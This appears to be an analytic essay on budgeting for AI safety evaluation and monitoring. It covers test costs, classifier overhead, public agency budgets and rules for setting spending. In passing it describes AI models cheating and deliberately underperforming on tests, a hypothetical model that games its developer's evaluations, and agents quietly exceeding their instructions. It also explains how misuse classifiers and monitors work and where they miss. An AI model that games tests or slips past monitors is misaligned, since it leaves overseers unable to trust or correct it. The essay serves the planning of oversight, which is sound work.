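At 3% of the human cost, one run on a 40-hour task that costs $4,000 in human time would cost $120. Six runs on each of 30 such tasks would cost $21,600 per model, assuming that 40 hours is about the model's 50% horizon. With one model per round, 5 rounds would cost $108,000 and 15 rounds would cost $324,000, nearly as much as the original baselines. The real cost could be higher, because Redwood Research's comparison covers only successful runs, and a run that gets stuck may keep adding costs until it reaches its limit. If tasks were eight times as long, each round would also cost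 eight times as much.

Open-ended tests can cost even more. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, each of the six AI models had a budget of up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder. One run each would allow up to $60,000 for a single task. METR also had to interview two of the project's leading human contributors to learn what the same improvements cost when people made them. The contributors estimated about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, which METR priced at $150 an hour.

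### Trials with people

To measure how much a model helps its users, researchers have to recruit people and give them different tools, because testing the model alone can't show this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

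At $100 an hour, eight hours of work costs $800 per participant. A hypothetical trial with 20 people on each of two models would cost $32,000 in wages, excluding computing and the researchers' own time. Because the working time is fixed, this cost does not double whenever the time horizon does. However, researchers need new participants each time they repeat a task, since previous participants would have an advantage. They also need a new task once the old one leaves too little room for improvement.

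Trials of biological or chemical risks may need laboratory space, materials and trained supervisors as well. Those costs depend on the experiment and on safety rules, so the time horizon would be of little use in forecasting them.

### A formula for monitoring

The cost of monitoring over any period is roughly

$$M = V s (c + f h)$$

Here $V$ is the volume of activity, such as the number of conversations or agent sessions, and $s$ is the share the developer reviews. Each automated review costs $c$. A person follows up on a share $f$ of the reviewed cases, at a cost of $h$ each.

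Suppose a developer automatically reviews each of one million sessions for 2 cents, and a person spends half an hour on each alert at $100 an hour.

| Share sent to a person | Automated review | Human follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $20,000 | $190,000 | $210,000 |
| 0.05% | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |

Making the automated review free would save $20,000 in either case. Reducing the alert rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would save $165,000. A developer that looks only at computing costs could choose a cheap monitor whose false alarms cost many times more than it saves.

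Those two percentages are the shares of ordinary traffic flagged by the 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's misuse classifiers, AI systems that check conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. The classifiers can block an answer without human review, so Anthropic may not have had the follow-up costs in the table.

### How the cost of misuse classifiers fell

The first version of Anthropic's classifier system, published in early 2025, added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Anthropic says the next version, published in January 2026, adds about 1%. For a model that costs $10 million to run, the cost of the classifiers would fall from $2.37 million to about $100,000.

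In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the researchers first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation before it, which made it harder to fool but expensive to run. They then added a cheaper classifier that checks everything first and passes suspicious cases to the expensive one. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. This arrangement cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4.

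Most of the remaining saving came from replacing the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the signals inside the model as it writes. The model produces those signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The final system used one-fortieth of the computing power of the high-compute classifier alone. The roughly 24-fold fall in overhead is a separate comparison, between the 2025 and 2026 systems.

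The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If the second classifier cost 20% as much to run as the main model, these checks would add 1.1% to the total cost, close to Anthropic's figure. The first stage still has to catch the dangerous exchanges, because the second checks only what the first sends it.

The low running cost doesn't include testing the system. People spent over 1,700 hours trying to get past it, which would cost more than $170,000 at $100 an hour. That is a small sum when spread over enough traffic. But a developer has to test again when it changes the model or when attackers find new methods, even if traffic stays the same.

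Budgeting 1% for monitoring in general would be a mistake, because these classifiers look for certain kinds of misuse in conversations. Working out whether an agent has quietly exceeded its instructions during a long project is harder, and the monitor may have to read hours of commands, files and messages.

### More to monitor, and less to read

Developers now also monitor internal agents and training runs, which can grow quickly without any new users. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, up 105%. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have risen by only about 1 point that month.

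Some of that increase may come from higher prices rather than more activity. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so researchers who switched would spend more even if they did the same work. A monitoring budget should therefore count sessions or tokens as well as dollars.

If monitoring added 1% to the cost of internal agents, it would cost $24 a day for the median researcher and $230 for one at the 90th percentile. At the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's older classifiers, it would cost about $570 and $5,450. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

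Each review may also cost more, because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Written reasoning makes monitoring easier, since a plan to cheat may appear there before the model acts on it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped to rule out deliberate underperformance.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task the model can complete without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). The model's 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is plausible because it was close to the limit of what the tests could measure. The researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

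When a model leaves out its reasoning, a monitor has to infer its intentions from its actions. A developer may need a stronger monitor, which raises $c$ in the formula, and people may have to examine more ambiguous cases, which raises $f$. Monitoring could then become more expensive as models improve, even if usage stayed the same.

### Ways to reduce the cost

A developer can't replace the model it is testing with a cheaper one, but it can use a cheaper model to grade answers or watch for misconduct. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost over 40 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A weaker monitor might miss what a stronger agent is doing, which a developer can check by planting known examples of misconduct and comparing how many each monitor catches.

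One way to reduce evaluation costs is to run fewer tasks. A task that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't help rank them. The information a task provides is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of passing, which is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate and 0.09 at 10%. Ndzomga therefore kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the remaining tasks still ranked the agents reliably.

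The shorter tests were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially when the software around the model changed. That is a serious drawback for safety teams, which need to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold rather than which of two agents is better. The method also fails when few tasks fall in the middle range, as on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where only four do. Ndzomga recommends full tests for new benchmarks, for occasional checks and when capability changes substantially.

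*EarlyEval* predicts during a run whether the agent will succeed, and ends the run once the outcome seems clear. This substantially reduced steps and tokens with little effect on success rates or rankings. For tests of dangerous abilities, it has the same drawback as Zheng and colleagues' stopping rule.

Automating parts of test writing and grading could reduce the cost of evaluation. METR already uses language models to find suspicious runs, so its reviewers have fewer to read. When METR had models design evaluations, it found that writing good tests is harder to automate. Models may still save time on parts of the job, such as setting up the software for a task that a person has designed.

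**Review a sample.** Reviewing 10,000 randomly chosen sessions measures how common a problem is about as precisely whether the total is one million or 100 million. Sampling can therefore stop the cost from rising with use. It is much less good at catching individual incidents. If there are $k$ independent incidents and a developer reviews a share $s$ of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one is

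$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With 10 incidents, a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a 20% sample has an 89% chance. With a single incident, the chance equals the share reviewed. A developer could run a cheap filter on everything and have people read a small random sample of what it didn't flag. The sample would show how often the filter misses incidents, although both could still miss a very rare failure.

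Developers could save money by sharing tests. If six of them split the $360,000 for baselines in the earlier example, each would pay $60,000. A shared system like the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also saves each developer from building its own. But the more people can access a test, the more likely it is to end up in a model's training data, which would make the results unreliable. Developers could share the cost and let one outside organisation keep the tasks private.

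### Problems that money can't solve quickly

Some experts aren't available at normal rates. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since a lot of them would have to quit their jobs. Higher pay would attract some people, but few people may know enough about a specialised danger, and developers may want to hire the same people to build models. A budget holder can prepare by booking experts before a model is ready and giving them shorter tasks.

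Outside evaluators also need access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that access for groups like METR depends on company policy, although lawmakers are slowly working on requirements for independent audits. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR's earlier assessment took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks, which would cost $176,000 at $100 an hour for a 40-hour week. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, and a larger budget would not have made it public.

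The hardest problem is that nobody yet knows how to build some of the tests. A computer can check whether a program works, but judging whether a model chose a good research direction may take months and still leave experts divided. Rein told AXRP that even METR's staff disagree about how capable current systems are. He also described a future model that understands exactly how its developer evaluates it and games the tests. Running the same tests more times would not help much against such a model, because it could behave well in all of them. Funding research might eventually produce better tests, but a developer can't count on having them in time for its next model.

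## What is spent now, and how much has been proposed

Governments spend far less on testing frontier models than developers spend on building them. AISI, the UK's testing institute, has £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT (2025), the government department that funds it, plans to give it £60 million a year after that, until 2029/30. DSIT says in a footnote that the money should "maintain current operations", so inflation will gradually reduce what AISI can do with it. In the steady growth case, frontier models would gain 42 ECI points between the first and last of those £60 million years.

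DSIT calls its figures a guide and can move money between programmes, so AISI may get more. While DSIT is holding some budgets flat, it plans to raise the budget of ARIA, an agency that funds speculative research, from £184 million to £400 million a year over the same period.

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, is smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put CAISI's current budget at $11 million and NIST's 2027 request for CAISI at $28 million. The administration made that request while proposing to cut NIST's total funding by more than half. It wants CAISI to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also to promote American AI abroad, so not all of the increase would pay for safety work.

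A bipartisan draft law, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The table compares these sums with Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, with pounds converted at $1.30. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

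| Public budget | Amount per year | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | 5 hours |
| CAISI, requested for 2027 | $28 million | 14 hours |
| AISI, from 2026/27 | £60 million | 38 hours |
| CAISI, under the draft law | $100 million | 2 days |

These ratios don't show whether public testing has enough money, because CAISI doesn't train frontier models and has no reason to spend what Anthropic does. If CAISI spent its whole $11 million budget on timing experts and nothing on its own staff, it could pay for about 30 sets of week-long tasks, at an illustrative cost of $360,000 per set. If the tasks became eight times as long, it could pay for fewer than four sets.

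Some of the money for public and non-profit work comes from the companies being examined. OpenAI is putting £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million run by AISI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AI companies also give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A test that uses $30,000 of free tokens adds nothing to METR's cash spending, so its accounts understate the cost of its work. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR would have to find the money to replace them.

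### What Anthropic spends on safety

Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports Anthropic's figures for a single sample week in July 2026. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research that week went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

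Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from the public filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took between half and three-quarters of total compute spending, and the July week was typical, safety research used roughly $270 million to $400 million of computing in those six months. The lower figure is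 24 times CAISI's budget for the whole year.

That estimate leaves out salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The estimate also leaves out most of the cost of delay. Gan notes that Anthropic says it has held back releases and limited early access so that its safety measures could keep up. Postponing a launch can cost a company a lot of revenue without increasing its safety budget.

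The 6% figure covers research, so a planner can't treat it as a monitoring budget. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its main internal platform, and it screened every action before the agents carried it out. The system blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. If each case took two hours at $100 an hour, this human review would cost $10,000 a week. The automated screening probably costs much more, since it covers everything the agents do.

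### What counts as safety

Much safety work also improves the product. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to exceed its authority and more appealing to customers. Suppose that a company uses 6% of its research compute for work that is clearly about safety and another 10% for work that serves both purposes. It could report a safety share of 6% or 16% for the same work, depending on whether it counts the second category.

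Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard way for companies to report how they divide their compute. Each company would log its computing jobs and label each one as serving customers, running misuse classifiers, capability research or other research. It would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research with little effect on capability, and 4% for misuse classifiers.

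In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend counting anything that improves capability at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They want to slow AI progress by limiting capability compute, so they consider calling a harmless project "capability" a smaller mistake than letting a company hide capability research under another name. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

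The strict definition suits a limit on capability research, but it would understate safety spending and leave a small safety share hard to verify. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could hold errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error exceeds the entire safety research share in their example.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses publication counts, which don't require confidential data, to check the common belief that Anthropic puts more into safety than its rivals do. But the counts leave out unpublished work, including most routine monitoring, and give a short paper the same weight as a year-long project.

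### Proposals for a fixed share

The best-known proposal is for AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for this in *Science* in 2024, as Gan notes. They argued that safety research was lagging behind while AI advanced quickly. The figure is better understood as a judgement that safety should be a major part of AI research, since it wasn't calculated from how much money would make AI safe.

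OpenAI made a narrower promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Because that amount is fixed, its share of OpenAI's compute falls as the total grows. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall from 20% to 10% after one year and to just over 1% after four.

OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for that research in May 2024, after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI had not published how much compute the team was using, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the pledge.

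| Figure | Share | Share of what | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research in one week | Safety work, excluding work that helps capability equally |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, used over four years | Aligning superintelligent AI |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use |

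Anthropic would need to increase the share of its research compute that goes to safety more than fivefold to reach a third. The real gap could be smaller, because Bengio and colleagues proposed a third of the whole budget and counted work on ethical use as well as safety.

Proposals in 2026 have focused more on compute. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that regulators set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research whose results are open to scrutiny, along with a monthly ceiling on risk. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much compute must go to safety research.

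### Where more safety compute could come from

A developer that gives a larger share of its compute to safety has to take that compute from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In his starting case, a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

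Taking compute for safety from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customer use does not. The delay gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

Gan assumes that extra compute helps safety research less and less:

$$y = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

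Here $s$ is the share of all compute that goes to safety research, and $y$ is how fast safety knowledge grows relative to the starting case. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because staff also learn by studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% makes knowledge grow only 21% faster, and raising it to a third makes it grow 79% faster.

In Gan's main scenario, an 18-month period of rapid progress carries a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI. Gan allows customers to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received in that period, which is enough to raise safety's share of compute to 14.8% throughout and cut the risk to 58%. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and reduces the share later, the risk falls to 51%. Using more compute for safety early works better because safety knowledge reduces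 every later risk, and because customers lose less when compute is scarce and models are weaker. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

Gan took the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research to match another of the project's judgements, that stricter regulation would reduce the risk to 40%. The percentages are therefore only as reliable as those guesses. His argument for spending early is more useful to a planner because it doesn't depend on the exact level of risk.

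Gan uses Anthropic's accounts to conclude that extra safety compute should come from capability research. In his model, that is the better source once research takes more than 64% of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

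A company that cut capability research could also fall behind its rivals if they didn't do the same, a risk that Gan's model represents only as a deadline. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

### Jones's case for spending at least 1% of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones bases his estimate on the risk rather than on a share of what AI companies spend. He notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

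In his model, society can consume its income now or spend part of it to improve its chances of surviving to consume later. A simplified version of that choice is to pick the spending per person, $x$, that maximises

$$y - x - v\,\delta(x)$$

where $y$ is income, $v$ is the value of a life and $\delta(x)$ is the risk of death that remains after the spending. The best choice is to keep spending until one more dollar reduces the risk by exactly $1/v$. With a life valued at $10 million, the last dollar per person has to cut the risk by one in 10 million. A large risk isn't enough to justify a large budget, because the money also has to reduce it.

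Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people don't care about future generations. In the investor's newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Klement reports that in one of Jones's cases, the justified amount is about four times what the US government spends on defence. That amount falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. It rises to 29.5% if people also value future generations.

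Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison shows that a rich country will bear costs on this scale, but not that the country got good value. Most of the Covid cost was also lost economic activity, which no government had to budget for.

The argument is weakest on how much risk the money would remove. One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion, more than 30 times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. The first few billion could fill obvious gaps in testing and monitoring, but nobody knows whether the last few billion would achieve anything, especially when experts are already scarce. Jones wrote that the question first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", as DT Next reports, and he told Gilson (2026) that he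 couldn't give an exact figure.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher minimum, estimating that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe, even at the very low risk levels that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has suggested. But the estimate assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome. No safety programme can guarantee that, so 10% is better understood as the value of solving the problem than as a budget for working on it.

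*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. If such an AI had good reasons to cooperate, the risk would be lower and less spending would be justified. But money would still be needed to address misuse by people, which Jones counts as one of his two main dangers.

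Shulman and Thornley argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving enormous weight to people who haven't been born. That seems right for at least the cheaper measures. CAISI's whole budget is about 3 cents per American, so if a life is valued at $10 million, it would pay for itself by reducing each person's risk of death by about one in 300 million.

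### Does any of this depend on acceleration?

None of these amounts depends on whether progress is speeding up. DSIT based AISI's budget on its current operations, and NIST justified its request for CAISI by citing specific threats and competition with other countries. Bengio and colleagues were worried about fast progress, but they proposed a fixed one-third share of research budgets, so the amount would grow only if those budgets did.

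Several state laws now require companies to publish their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites "the rapid pace of acceleration" to argue that governments need to do more than that. This argument supports stronger regulation but doesn't imply a particular level of spending.

In Gan's model, AI speeds up its own development, but the pace hardly affected who should pay. The threshold at which capability research becomes the cheaper source moved by less than 3 percentage points when he halved the period of rapid progress to 9 months or doubled it to 36. The model can't be used to estimate how much a faster pace should add to a budget, because the amount customers could give up was a policy choice he made in advance.

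Faster progress affects Jones's argument because it could bring the danger forward. Avoiding a 1% risk is worth about 5% of GDP a year if the money can be spent over 20 years, and about 10% a year if there are only 10. The total is the same, so acceleration alone is a reason to spend sooner. It is also a reason to spend more in total if it makes catastrophe more likely. But a shorter period gives researchers less time to find solutions. If 10 years of work could remove only half the risk that 20 years could, the most worth spending would fall to about 5% a year.

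## Choosing a spending rule when the growth rate is uncertain

A developer has to set next year's testing budget before it knows how fast its models will improve. With the 4-point buffer and one-month lag used earlier, it would need about 2 rounds of testing in the slow case, 5 in the steady case and 15 in the fast case. It could budget a fixed sum, a fixed share of its development spending, or a sum that rises when some measure passes a set level. It could also build up capacity early and keep money in reserve.

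The table compares these rules over one year, using invented figures. The fixed sum pays for 5 rounds. The fixed share would also have paid for 5 last year, but now pays for 10 because development spending has doubled. Under the trigger rule, the developer starts at 5 rounds a year. In the fast case, it takes three months to notice the faster pace and three more to expand to 15 rounds a year. With early investment, the developer has the staff and equipment for 15 rounds from the start but runs only the ones it needs.

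| Rule | Slow case (2 rounds needed) | Steady case (5 needed) | Fast case (15 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 3 unused | Enough | 10 missing |
| Fixed share | 8 unused | 5 unused | 5 missing |
| Trigger | 3 unused | Enough | 5 missing, all in the first six months |
| Early investment with a reserve | Idle capacity for 13 | Idle capacity for 10 | Enough |

### A fixed sum or a fixed share

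A fixed sum lets a testing team offer permanent jobs and sign long contracts, and nobody can cut it by disputing a measurement. It suits slow capability growth and work whose cost hardly depends on capability, such as reading a random sample of sessions.

A fixed annual budget fails when a year is too long to wait to change spending. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025 and was meant to be yearly. By October its leaders had to issue an early update, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. A testing team with a fixed budget can also do extra work mid-year, but only by dropping other work.

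A safety budget set as a fixed share of development spending grows without anyone having to ask for more. This rule works best for monitoring, because a company that sells more use of its models has more to monitor. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. A monitoring budget set as a fixed share of that revenue would have grown 15-fold in two years. Even this could be too little if prices fell, since use would then grow faster than revenue.

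Spending a fixed share on testing and monitoring suits steady capability growth, as long as investment is steady too. Testing needs depend on capability, which doesn't rise in proportion to investment. In the steady case, a developer needs about 5 rounds of testing a year whether its revenue triples or stays flat. Underfunding testing is more dangerous than overfunding it. A testing budget tied to Anthropic's training compute would have kept growing at its old rate while the pace of progress roughly doubled. In a downturn, a fixed share would also cut the monitoring budget while customers kept using the same models.

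### A budget that rises on a trigger

A trigger lets a developer spend extra money only when there is evidence that it needs to. Managers also agree to the increase before they know which project will have to give up the money. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks already tie safeguards and further evaluation to capability thresholds, and a budget could work the same way. The rule suits a year in which growth starts out steady and speeds up slowly enough for the developer to notice.

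Saturated tests can hide a change in the growth rate. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a model that starts at 95% would reach 98.8% after six months of steady growth and 99.7% after six months of fast growth. The fast pace is nearly double the steady one, but the scores differ by less than a point, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference. *wunan's shortform* quotes a similar complaint about an Anthropic system card, in which all the company's tests of AI R&D ability were close to saturation.

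A trigger can also act late because it covers the wrong models. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's November report. The estimate later rose from 1.7 to 1.9 only when it included unreleased models, so a rule that released money at 1.8 would not have released any until they were included.

Too little data can cause a false alarm instead. In April, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Anthropic's range of speed-up estimates for Claude Mythos Preview into time-horizon doubling times of 0.7 to 1.6 months. A developer that lengthened its tasks at that rate for a year would have made them between 180 and 145,000 times as long. Capping each increase would prevent this, as would waiting for a second model's results to confirm the estimate, though waiting would delay the trigger.

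The oversight workload may be a better trigger for spending than capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI systems that do research can widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check, but they can also narrow it by freeing people from routine work and leaving detailed logs. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking several signs together, such as how often staff use AI for high-stakes decisions and how many defects they later find in its work. A rise in both is more worrying than a rise in only one.

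Some of the data already exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's system for reviewing agents' past actions flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them. The number people see would be a bad spending trigger on its own, since it could stay at 50 simply because the reviewers have no time for more. A developer would also have to check some of the cases that never reached the reviewers.

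Mint also reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A trigger set at 10% would have released money months before METR published its estimate, but a trigger that early also risks releasing money for an acceleration that never comes.

### Early investment with a reserve

The argument for spending early is that some purchases are useful in every growth case, and some can't be made quickly. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* applies similar reasoning to government policy. It recommends that the United States take "low-regret" steps now, which would have few downsides if the risks of automated AI research prove overblown, so that it can slow development later if it has to.

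This rule suits the fast case best, but tests also go out of date soonest in that case. On a test where scores rise as steeply as on ARC-AGI, going from 20% to 80% takes 26 months in the slow case, 11 in the steady case and 6 in the fast case. If a developer bought two years' worth of such tests in January, its models could outgrow the first batch by summer in the fast case, and it might have misjudged how hard the later ones needed to be.

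The early money should go to things that last, such as trained staff, secure computers, software for running tests and agreements with outside evaluators. The reserve can pay for writing tasks and timing people on them, closer to the date when the developer will use the tasks. Other departments will want the reserve, so somebody needs written authority to spend it, and the finance team shouldn't be able to take it back because it has gone unused for six months.

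### How many rounds to pay for

Shops face a similar problem when they have to order stock before they know how much customers will buy. The standard answer is the newsvendor formula, named after a seller who buys newspapers each morning and can't return the unsold ones. The seller should stock enough to meet demand with probability

$$q = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_e}$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of being one paper short and $c_e$ is the cost of having one left over. One more paper is worth buying as long as the chance that somebody will want it, times $c_s$, is greater than the chance that nobody will, times $c_e$.

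As a made-up example, suppose a developer gives the slow case a 20% chance and the other two 40% each. Two rounds would then have a 20% chance of being enough, 5 rounds a 60% chance, and 15 rounds a 100% chance. If a missing round is as bad as an unused one, $q$ is 0.5 and the developer should fund 5 rounds. If a missing round is four times as bad, $q$ is 0.8. Five rounds have only a 60% chance of being enough, so the developer should fund 15.

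The average costs give the same answers. The last two columns count the cost of one unused round as 1.

| Rounds funded | Average unused | Average missing | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a missing round is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | **4.6** | 16.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 | **6.6** |

The best choice changes from 5 rounds to 15 once a missing round is more than 1.5 times as bad as an unused one. With these probabilities, 10 rounds is never the single best choice.

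Different chances can also change the answer.

| Chances (slow, steady, fast) | Equal costs | Missing round costs 4 times as much | Missing round costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 15 rounds |
| 30%, 55%, 15% | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If a missing round is $m$ times as bad as an unused one, the developer should budget for fast growth whenever its probability is above $1/(1+m)$. That is 20% when $m$ is 4 and about 5% when $m$ is 20. People who disagree about growth can therefore still agree on a budget if they all think a missing round would be much worse than an unused one.

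In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the damage were $100 billion, and missing one monitoring round raised its probability by one in 100,000. The expected loss would be $1 million, about 18 times the $56,000 that a METR-sized round might cost at the higher price per run. Nobody knows whether one in 100,000 is close to right. A company that counts only its own losses would also calculate a lower ratio of expected loss to cost than a government would, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

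### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats every missing round as equally bad. In the fast case, a developer with 5 rounds a year instead of 15 would run them 2.4 months apart, with a month's lag. Its models would gain about 7.7 points from the start of one round to the end of the next, nearly twice its buffer. A third of the rounds would give much less than a third of the protection, unless the developer also applied its safeguards at a lower level of capability.

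The number of rounds to fund can also depend on small differences between guesses. With a cost ratio of 4, a forecaster who gives the fast case a 15% chance would fund 5 rounds, and one who gives it a 25% chance would fund 15. No evidence on AI progress is good enough to choose between those probabilities. When a budget depends on that difference, it is better to say so than to present 15 rounds as a calculated result.

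The formula also cannot account for a case nobody included in it, such as growth too fast for any number of rounds to be enough.

Finally, a developer can add rounds during the year, whereas a newspaper seller can order only once. This is a good reason to fund fewer rounds at the start, but only if the developer can add more quickly.

### Ordering capacity before the trend is certain

Some preparation, such as reaching agreements with outside evaluators, takes a long time. METR began assessing Anthropic in August, but the company had started the process earlier in the year, "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", according to a statement by Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced. If Anthropic had waited for proof of an acceleration, METR probably could not have reported in November.

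Anthropic moved faster with its embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working inside the company. Amodei promised them on 12 September, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six people from METR had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. But Scripps News points out that METR has tested models for Anthropic for years. Anthropic's other partnerships were still at an early stage in mid-October. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish.

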